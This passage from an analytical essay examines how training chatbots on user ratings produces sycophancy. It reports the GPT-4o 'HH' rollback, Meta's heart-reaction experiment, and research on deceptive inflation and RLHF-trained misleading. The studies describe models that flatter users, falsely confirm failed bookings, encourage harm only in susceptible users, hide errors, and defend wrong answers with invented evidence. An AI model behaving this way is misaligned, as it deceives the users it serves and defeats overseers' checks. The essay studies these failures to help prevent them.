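This fits the conjecture about author-coupled ratings, since Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, but other differences between the datasets could also explain it. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement, and such users preferred validation more strongly. Its voters also chose whichever answer they personally liked. Community Alignment had more questions about people's views of themselves, and its annotators may have approached the task with differing values in mind.

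Some results don't fit the idea that authorship is the main cause. HH-RLHF had the largest overall gap, though its raters were only asked to imagine themselves as the user. Within Chatbot Arena, the preference reversed to −3.5 points among users who had made a false claim but invited criticism. The American annotators of Community Alignment favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when a factual claim was false, so that dataset's apparent resistance to flattery isn't uniform. The contrast gives the conjecture only weak support. A proper test would have users and independent annotators rate the same answers, and then train a chatbot on each set of ratings.

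The grading adds further uncertainty because three language models' grades were only moderately consistent on which answers contained unwarranted agreement (kappas of 0.39 to 0.52). Still, all three sets of grades showed a positive overall gap in every dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train a model on the choices, so their study measures how biased the ratings are but not how that bias would affect a trained model.

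### Agreement without human raters

Companies can replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against written criteria. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as a reason to consider this, because an AI judge needn't inherit the raters' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the criteria can reintroduce the bias.

The researchers began with a list of values that others had observed in conversations with Claude, and picked 20 that seemed especially likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A language model, whose instructions didn't mention sycophancy, then wrote grading criteria for each value. For social harmony, it wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, it also wrote criteria favouring the opposite of each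 value.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each set of criteria. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show a value wrongly failed to challenge a claim in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show its opposite. The gap grew steadily, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, as expected if more optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward. A model trained with neutral criteria scored 37.9%, only about two points below the models trained to show a value.

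The researchers chose these 20 values for their likely effect, and when they repeated the experiment with 20 random ones, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that kind-sounding criteria can teach sycophancy, at least to one small model, but it doesn't show how often companies' criteria do so.

Some agreement appears without any further training. Many chatbots now store facts about their users, which the model receives with each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with doubtful claims, first alone and then after a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user. The profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, which suggests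 that the models were responding to information about the user and not simply to a longer prompt.

The profiles and messages were synthetic, and real memories are usually patchier, so the effect in daily use may be smaller. Ratings may still play a role, since earlier training may have made the models more likely to adjust their answers to suit the user described to them. But a company whose chatbot became more flattering after gaining a memory feature could check its latest ratings for the cause and find nothing wrong with them.

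### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

One response is to stop optimising for immediate approval. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer an optional mode trained and evaluated on people's long-term well-being, including whether users later regret a decision. They acknowledge that training tends to use ratings instead because ratings are plentiful, while long-term outcomes arrive late and are hard to observe.

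Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the ratings and corrects the reward. When the user's belief is false, the company subtracts a fixed amount *λ* from the reward of any answer that agrees with it. They prove that one value of *λ* stops training from increasing agreement while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. For a given prompt, it is

*λ* = (1/*β*) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀),

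or zero if this is negative. Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(*βr*) over the agreeing answers and *m*₀ is its average over the corrections. In the 60:40 example, *m*₁/*m*₀ is 1.5 to the power of *β*, so *λ* is ln 1.5, or 0.41, at any pressure. This is exactly the advantage that the raters gave to agreement. With the penalty in place, the chatbot still agrees 30% of the time after training, and everything else that it learned from the ratings remains. The penalty prevents an increase but doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before.

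Computing a separate *λ* for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar method in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), and found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the answers chosen by best-of-*N* selection less sycophantic. OpenAI followed the same general idea when it used an agreeableness score as a reward signal for GPT-5. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested whether their smallest possible penalty preserves more of a chatbot's other abilities than a cruder one.

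To apply the penalty, the company must know whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong, and both can be hard to establish. A chatbot can support a user through what it mentions, without endorsing anything outright, and under strong pressure it may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. A company that can't tell whether the user is right may end up penalising agreement in general, even when the chatbot is accepting a valid correction.

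Training against one kind of agreement can affect the other even when the examples are chosen carefully. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on two skills. The first was holding firm when the model had answered correctly and a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure. The second was changing its answer when it had answered incorrectly and received a note with evidence for the right answer. They then trained the models on examples of holding firm.

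On a set of fact-checking questions, this training reduced the rate at which Llama 3.1 abandoned correct answers by 32.9 percentage points. But the share of its mistakes that the model corrected after seeing the evidence also fell, by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 points when the user presented the same evidence as their own view. A chatbot like this might keep giving the wrong tax threshold even after the founder had pasted in the tax office's page.

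The training made three of the four models give in to pressure less often on all four sets of questions. The side effect appeared in 9 of those 12 cases, where the models became worse at using evidence in at least one of its two forms. On questions about lesser-known people and works, however, Llama 3.1 improved at both skills. The fourth model, Qwen3, seldom gave in to pressure before the training, which made it give in more often.

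Ma and colleagues also trained the models on both skills at once. This helped, but in 7 of 16 cases the skills still didn't improve together. Inside the models, they found that many of the same components were involved in yielding to pressure and in responding to evidence, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

This evidence bears only indirectly on the penalty, because Ma and colleagues trained their models on pairs of good and bad answers, without a reward model, and the largest had only about eight billion parameters. In theory, Shapira and colleagues' penalty does not change the reward when the user is right. But Ma and colleagues' examples of holding firm also came only from cases where the user was wrong, and their models still became less responsive to users who were right.

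## What happened when companies and researchers trained on user ratings

OpenAI and Meta have both trained chatbots on their users' reactions and published some of the results. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere did the same with simulated users, which let them study harms they couldn't ethically risk with real people. Each time, the chatbot became more popular with the users rating it, as the mathematics predicts, but also picked up habits its developers hadn't wanted.

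### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on users' choices before the update it had to withdraw. ChatGPT offered people these side-by-side choices millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal story reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions trained heavily on the choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), voters liked it far more than the company had expected. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose sharply. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

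The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and gave it fresher data. OpenAI found each change beneficial when tested separately, but believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the reward weights can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward and 3 points higher on the thumbs reward. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the flattering answer ends up 0.2 points behind, and training discourages it. At 30%, it ends up 0.2 points ahead, and training encourages it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights.

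OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

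Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI knew what kind of fault the model might have and only hadn't measured it. Its launch process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI decided to launch HH because users who had tried it liked it.

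OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious faults, such as fuelling users' anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

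### What the complaints did and didn't fix

OpenAI corrected the fault quickly, as the commercial feedback loop is supposed to make companies do. It took about as long as Anthropic took for the fastest of its six repairs to Claude. The rollback was already under way when Nolan (2025) reported the complaints on 29 April in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*.

Other observers blamed the company's use of feedback. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) cited the technology writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement" and that fixing one update wouldn't change this. The Times's reporting supports part of his argument, since users had preferred HH and returned more often when using it. If nobody had complained publicly, OpenAI would have had no reason to withdraw HH based on those measures.

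OpenAI also removed only the most blatant flattery in response to the complaints. It went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which was sycophantic too. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. GPT-4o remained the default until August. HH's praise was excessive enough that vocal users noticed it and saw it as a failure, but users could continue to reward GG's milder praise.

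Two things may explain why people in the A/B test liked a model that the public mocked days later. An A/B test averages over everyone in it, including the many people who would never write a complaint, whereas a few vocal users can start a public outcry. People in the test also saw only their own compliments. After the launch, they could see on social media that ChatGPT was calling other people geniuses too, which may have made the praise harder to believe. OpenAI hasn't published data that would distinguish between these explanations.

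In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if OpenAI measured satisfaction by something other than return visits. People came back to HH more often, so a company using that measure would still have chosen HH.

Frequent use is a poor sign of benefit. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. The stakes can therefore be much higher than an annoying tone, but nobody can tell from these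 cases how many of the crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

OpenAI also promised to change how it approves launches. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let personality or honesty problems block a release even when A/B results looked good, and give more weight to the judgment of people who try the model. These changes address the decision about HH more directly than a new feedback measure would, because the company had received the right warning from Model Behavior and overruled it.

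### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

In August 2025, four months after complaints led OpenAI to withdraw one flattering version of GPT-4o, the company replaced the model with GPT-5. GPT-5 was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But many users found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. After users complained, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

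GPT-4o's supporters told OpenAI that they liked its warmth and conversational style and needed more time to move creative work to another model, so they wanted more than flattery.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to respond. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced more competitive pressure than ever. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on LM Arena, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He gave the top of the LM Arena ranking as an example of where the company should be.

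This didn't necessarily repeat the April mistake. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and safety systems. By then it was also scoring answers for sycophancy. But outsiders can't check how much weight user signals now have, and a company trying to increase daily use will be tempted to raise that weight.

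On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, apart from some custom versions that organisations could keep until April. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that feedback from its supporters had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could also adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The 0.1% probably understates how many people wanted to keep GPT-4o, because only paying customers could choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% was still about 100,000 people a day. Some of them found GPT-5.2 so cold that they tried to recreate the old model through OpenAI's service for developers.

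OpenAI has kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone since then. In May 2026 it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default. The model asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions in casual conversations and uses more of what ChatGPT knows about the user. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI tested it on difficult conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and found 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than with GPT-5.3 Instant. Using feedback this way is safer than rewarding approval, because engineers use the flags only to choose which answers to check. But the figure measures accuracy, not agreement with users, and the greater use of personal context could increase agreement, as short user profiles did in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

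### Meta's training on hearts

Meta's experiment shows the effect of training on ratings more clearly, because the three versions Han and colleagues tested differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
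| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on a separate test | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their results show that both got worse. The 4% and 16% falls in helpfulness can mislead, because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero and only differences between scores are meaningful. If the scores are read as log-odds, the gap of 0.25 between the first version and the most heavily trained one means that trained annotators would prefer the first version's answer about 56% of the time. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52%.

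Safety worsened by 1.4 percentage points at the lower weight and no further at the higher one. It might have worsened more without a separate reward for safety. The researchers tried to filter out the examples that taught the heart model to score justified refusals lower, but this barely reduced the bias, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. Nothing would stop a chatbot trained on hearts alone from learning that users dislike refusals.

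The most visible change was in tone, as answers became bubblier and used more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Among the most common uses of the chatbot, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People may be especially open to flattery in these conversations, but the researchers measured how positive the answers were, not whether they agreed with users who were wrong. More positive answers can be harmless, such as a more cheerful reply to "thank you". The experiment shows convincingly that training on ratings can raise ratings in a real product, but it provides little evidence of how much of the extra approval went to rewarded failures.

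A clearer fault was that the most heavily trained version began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic rest of the day, and it kept saying goodbye as the gibberish continued. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often used hearts to end a conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

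These goodbyes can explain only a little of the rise in hearts. In the most heavily trained version, the share of answers containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If each of those answers was twice as likely as average to earn a heart, they would have raised total hearts by about 2%, but the actual rise was 28%. The warmer tone is the most likely cause of the rest.

Training on hearts may not make a failure rarer even when users notice it, because hearts don't record annoyance. For example, a chatbot that ends a conversation too early presumably annoys its users, but an irritated user leaves no heart, and neither does an indifferent one, so the reward model gets the same signal from both. Thumbs-down ratings might have revealed the irritation if enough people had given them.

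OpenAI's HH had the opposite fault of doing too much to keep people talking. The difference may come from the user reactions each company used, since Meta's users gave hearts when they were leaving, while OpenAI chose HH partly because people returned to it. Training on "what users like" can push a chatbot in opposite directions, depending on which reaction the company counts and when users give it.

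Han and colleagues found that lowering the weight on hearts effectively limited the goodbyes, and thought 0.1 was a good balance. They also suggested counting hearts only when an answer has a high helpfulness score, which would still reward a goodbye to somebody who was leaving but not one in reply to a greeting. The second method should work for faults that trained annotators can see, but it would do less to limit flattery that the annotators also enjoy.

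### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, deliberately studied users who reward harmful answers. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, Llama talked to simulated users, and another language model estimated how satisfied each user would be. The researchers then trained Llama towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

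The simulated users approached the chatbot in four settings.

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence, and liked being encouraged. The chatbot learned to encourage them and sometimes offered practical advice.
- **Booking.** Users wanted a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
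- **Advice on a first step.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions through their questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Before that, the model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Training also produced the same behaviours in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

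At first all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded encouragement to do harm. Even when they made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage them to do harm while giving everyone else sound advice. It could do this without being told who was gullible, as long as something in the background descriptions distinguished the two groups.

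Training rewards a chatbot for giving harmful answers only to the susceptible 2% of users, because the other 98% never see those answers and so never mark them down. Suppose a harmful answer earns 1 point more than a sound one from a susceptible user and 1 point less from anyone else. A chatbot that gives harmful answers to everybody loses an average of 0.96 points per conversation. If it can tell the users apart and gives harmful answers only to the 2%, it gains an average of 0.02 points.

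Independent annotators are harder to exploit this way, because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. When the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, the prompt may reveal what they want to hear, and a memory of earlier chats may reveal more. This is another reason to suspect that users' ratings encourage sycophancy more than annotators' do.

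The usual tests mostly failed to detect the change. Even models trained only with susceptible users often scored no worse than before on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores showed no difference. The test prompts didn't contain the signs of a susceptible user that triggered the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on the public tests, so a company relying on those scores could have thought the problem was solved.

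The other remedy was to have GPT-4o mini check conversations for harm before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried four versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy and politics, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned from the borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users may never realise that a software error prompted this discouragement, whereas they can discover a false confirmation at the airport.

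When the researchers let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes alongside plans to manipulate them. It almost never led the model to withhold the advice. A developer who read this reasoning might notice the manipulation, but models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reach an answer, so finding no manipulation there would be only weak evidence that the model wasn't manipulating users.

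The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided what their simulated users would reward. The experiments can't show that 2% of real users would reward encouragement to take drugs, only that a model can learn to find such users if they exist. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, because harmful actions there always led to a good experience. Language models also simulated the users and judged most of the harm, and real people may be less predictable. The booking result depends least on these choices, since a false confirmation is likely to please anyone who can't see the error message.

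Evidence from real people supports parts of the result. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading people about factual questions and code. The raters weren't the models' own users, and the stakes were lower. The higher ratings for risky conversations with Claude also suggest that some users reward answers that may harm them. Neither study shows a commercial chatbot singling out susceptible people.

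GPT-4o's April update made the model flatter users so indiscriminately that the more sceptical ones complained within hours. If the model had learned to flatter only users who welcomed it, the sceptics would have had no flattery to complain about.

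## Failures users never notice

People could see GPT-4o's flattery and complained about it, but the founder couldn't tell that her tax threshold was wrong, so she didn't complain. To find faults like this, a company has to know why its users miss them.

Some harm arrives after the rating. The founder presses thumbs-up today, and the tax office bills her next year.

Other harm never becomes visible to any individual user, however long they wait, but can be detected in data from many users. Suppose a chatbot's pricing advice costs small businesses 3% of their revenue on average. Revenue varies between these businesses by perhaps 30% for other reasons, so no owner could spot the loss in her own accounts. Comparing 2,000 businesses that took the advice with 2,000 similar ones that didn't would probably reveal it.

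Users may also lack the expertise to recognise a harm, even when they have all the evidence. This is the problem with credence goods, such as the founder's needlessly expensive insurance policy.

### Why training leaves them alone or makes them worse

According to the mathematics of RLHF, training on ratings doesn't change how common a fault is if the fault is unrelated to the ratings, but makes it more common if it tends to accompany something users like. Suppose half of a chatbot's tax answers state a threshold confidently, and 40% of those are wrong. The other half suggest checking with the tax office, and 20% of those are wrong, so the overall error rate is 30%. If users prefer the confident answers 60:40, training at a pressure of 5 raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 88%, and the error rate rises to about 38%.

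A fault can also spread because hiding it earns a better rating than admitting it, as with the chatbot that learned to confirm bookings it hadn't made. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did.

### Rewarding the appearance of success

Many chatbots now run software, search the web or fill in forms, and much of this happens out of the user's sight. Let *s* stand for everything that happened and *G*(*s*) for how good it really was for the user. The user sees only a record *o*, such as a log or a final message, and has to guess the rest. If *B*(*s* | *o*) is the probability that the user gives to *s* after seeing *o*, the work looks this good to them:

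*L*(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) × *G*(*s*),

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened. With enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF trains the system to maximise the average of *L*, when the user wants it to maximise the average of *G*.

Users overestimate the work when *L* is greater than *G* and underestimate it when *L* is less. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a system's behaviour with the behaviour that is truly best for the user. In deceptive inflation, users overestimate the system's work by more, on average, than they would the best behaviour, and the work also looks better to them. In overjustification, users underestimate the work by less than they would the best behaviour, but its true value is lower because the system gives up too much of that value to show users that its work is good.

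The main example is an AI agent that installs software. The agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver. It can then stop or try to install a second program, CUDA, which earns 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure loses 6 points, because the user dislikes concealment. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failure.

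The table gives the average result for two versions of the example. In one, the installation works half the time, and a user who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. In the other, the installation works 10% of the time, and the user thinks that chance is 90%.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value, works 50% of the time | How it looks | True value, works 10% of the time | How it looks |
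|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and reports any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

When the installation works half the time, hiding errors looks better to the user than reporting them, even though reporting them is best for the user. A success is worth 11 points, including the driver. After a hidden failure, the user thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped (worth 1) or concealed an error (worth −5), and so values the silent log at −2. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 on average, and training teaches the agent to do it, which is deceptive inflation. Even this fairly suspicious user would have to think concealment more than 83% likely before honest reporting looked better.

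More suspicion can backfire, though. When the installation rarely works, the agent should stop after the driver. But stopping leaves the same silent log as a hidden failure, and the very suspicious user marks it down heavily. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

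They also prove that these failures don't depend on the numbers in the example. If the behaviour that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, the trained system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always leave the same visible record and that raters choose between records according to *L*, with some random error.

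The result also depends on users not knowing how the system usually behaves. If they knew its habits exactly and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average even if they saw nothing. No real user comes close, but a user who knew that an agent's installations fail half the time would be less likely to assume that a silent log meant success.

Training could instead account for what raters couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their small examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four, while the corrected method found it in three, once by luck. But to use the corrected method, companies would have to estimate what users believe about the events they didn't see. Even if companies knew those beliefs perfectly, there would sometimes be several possible accounts of what the user wants, some of which would still favour hiding errors.

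### Wrong answers that look right

In these examples, the log hid the fault. Users can also run out of time to find a mistake even when they have everything they need to find it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training makes such mistakes harder to catch.

The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model picked one of two answers to each question and argued for it. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programs. They had noticed that people usually check code with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

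They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which were which. Readers had three minutes per question to consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
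|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With one of the reward models, readers' judgments were less accurate than a coin toss. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so they weren't being lazy.

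The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. Before training, a model might begin by arguing for one answer and end up arguing for the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programs that the trained models wrote were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the model's attempt at the same problem before training.

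These models were small and much weaker than today's. A user with hours to check an answer would also catch more errors than someone with three minutes, but most people rate a chatbot's answer within seconds. The evaluators also had no stake in the answers, whereas a founder who hopes her plan is sound may look less hard for the flaw.

### Users who misjudge their own results

People can be just as wrong about work they have done themselves with an AI's help as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were about a model's work.

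In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks with security pitfalls. One task was to write code that adds a name to a database. A careless solution works until somebody types a database command instead of a name. Of the participants, 33 had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, and the other 14 worked without it. On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often, yet they were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The flaws didn't stop the programs from working, so two of the researchers had to examine every solution to find them.

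The size of this problem is uncertain. The study was small and found only mixed effects on its one task in C. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which AI suggestions led to only 10% more security bugs in C, and a replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the lasting lesson is about programmers' confidence, because a programmer who doesn't know about an attack can't mark an assistant down for leaving the code open to it.

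Security experts can see this kind of flaw in a single program. Lost time is harder to detect, because even an expert can't tell how long a task would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured it for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for.

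Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The study had only sixteen developers, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) considers the evidence for the gap between belief and reality stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, because even the low end of that interval is far from the 20% time saving developers thought they had made. Each developer did only about 15 tasks on average, of very different lengths, and each task only once, so they had almost no chance of noticing a difference of this size from their own experience.

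The slowdown itself may be out of date. In a follow-up begun in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Neither result is clearly different from zero. METR believes the true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR calls the data very weak evidence for how much AI's effect on speed has changed since early 2025.

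The follow-up also didn't compare developers' beliefs with their measured speed, so nobody knows whether they have become better at judging it. In a survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The survey's respondents may have been right, since they used newer tools and chose what to use them for. The 2025 trial shows only that developers can report a speedup when AI has slowed them down.

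Someone who finds programming with AI less tiring might accept a small loss of time, but the developers didn't know they were making this trade.

Mistaken judgments matter more in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK each imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. They had to name the conditions they might have and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which for most people was a web search or their own knowledge.

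When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. For people who consulted the same models, the figures were less than 34.5% and less than 44.2%. These people were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

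Much of the problem arose in the conversations between users and models. In a sample of 30 chats, 16 users left out important details in their first message. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many users didn't include it in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct, a share that would have been much higher if users had been good at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

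Two users described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only one answer, so neither could know that the model was inconsistent. A doctor could have recognised the bad advice immediately, while a real patient might have discovered it within hours, too late to do anything.

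The participants weren't actually ill, and the models are now old. The study measured people's decisions, so it can't show how they would have rated the advice. But it suggests that a better model alone may not be enough, because these models could already provide far more information than their users got out of them.

### Making the harm visible

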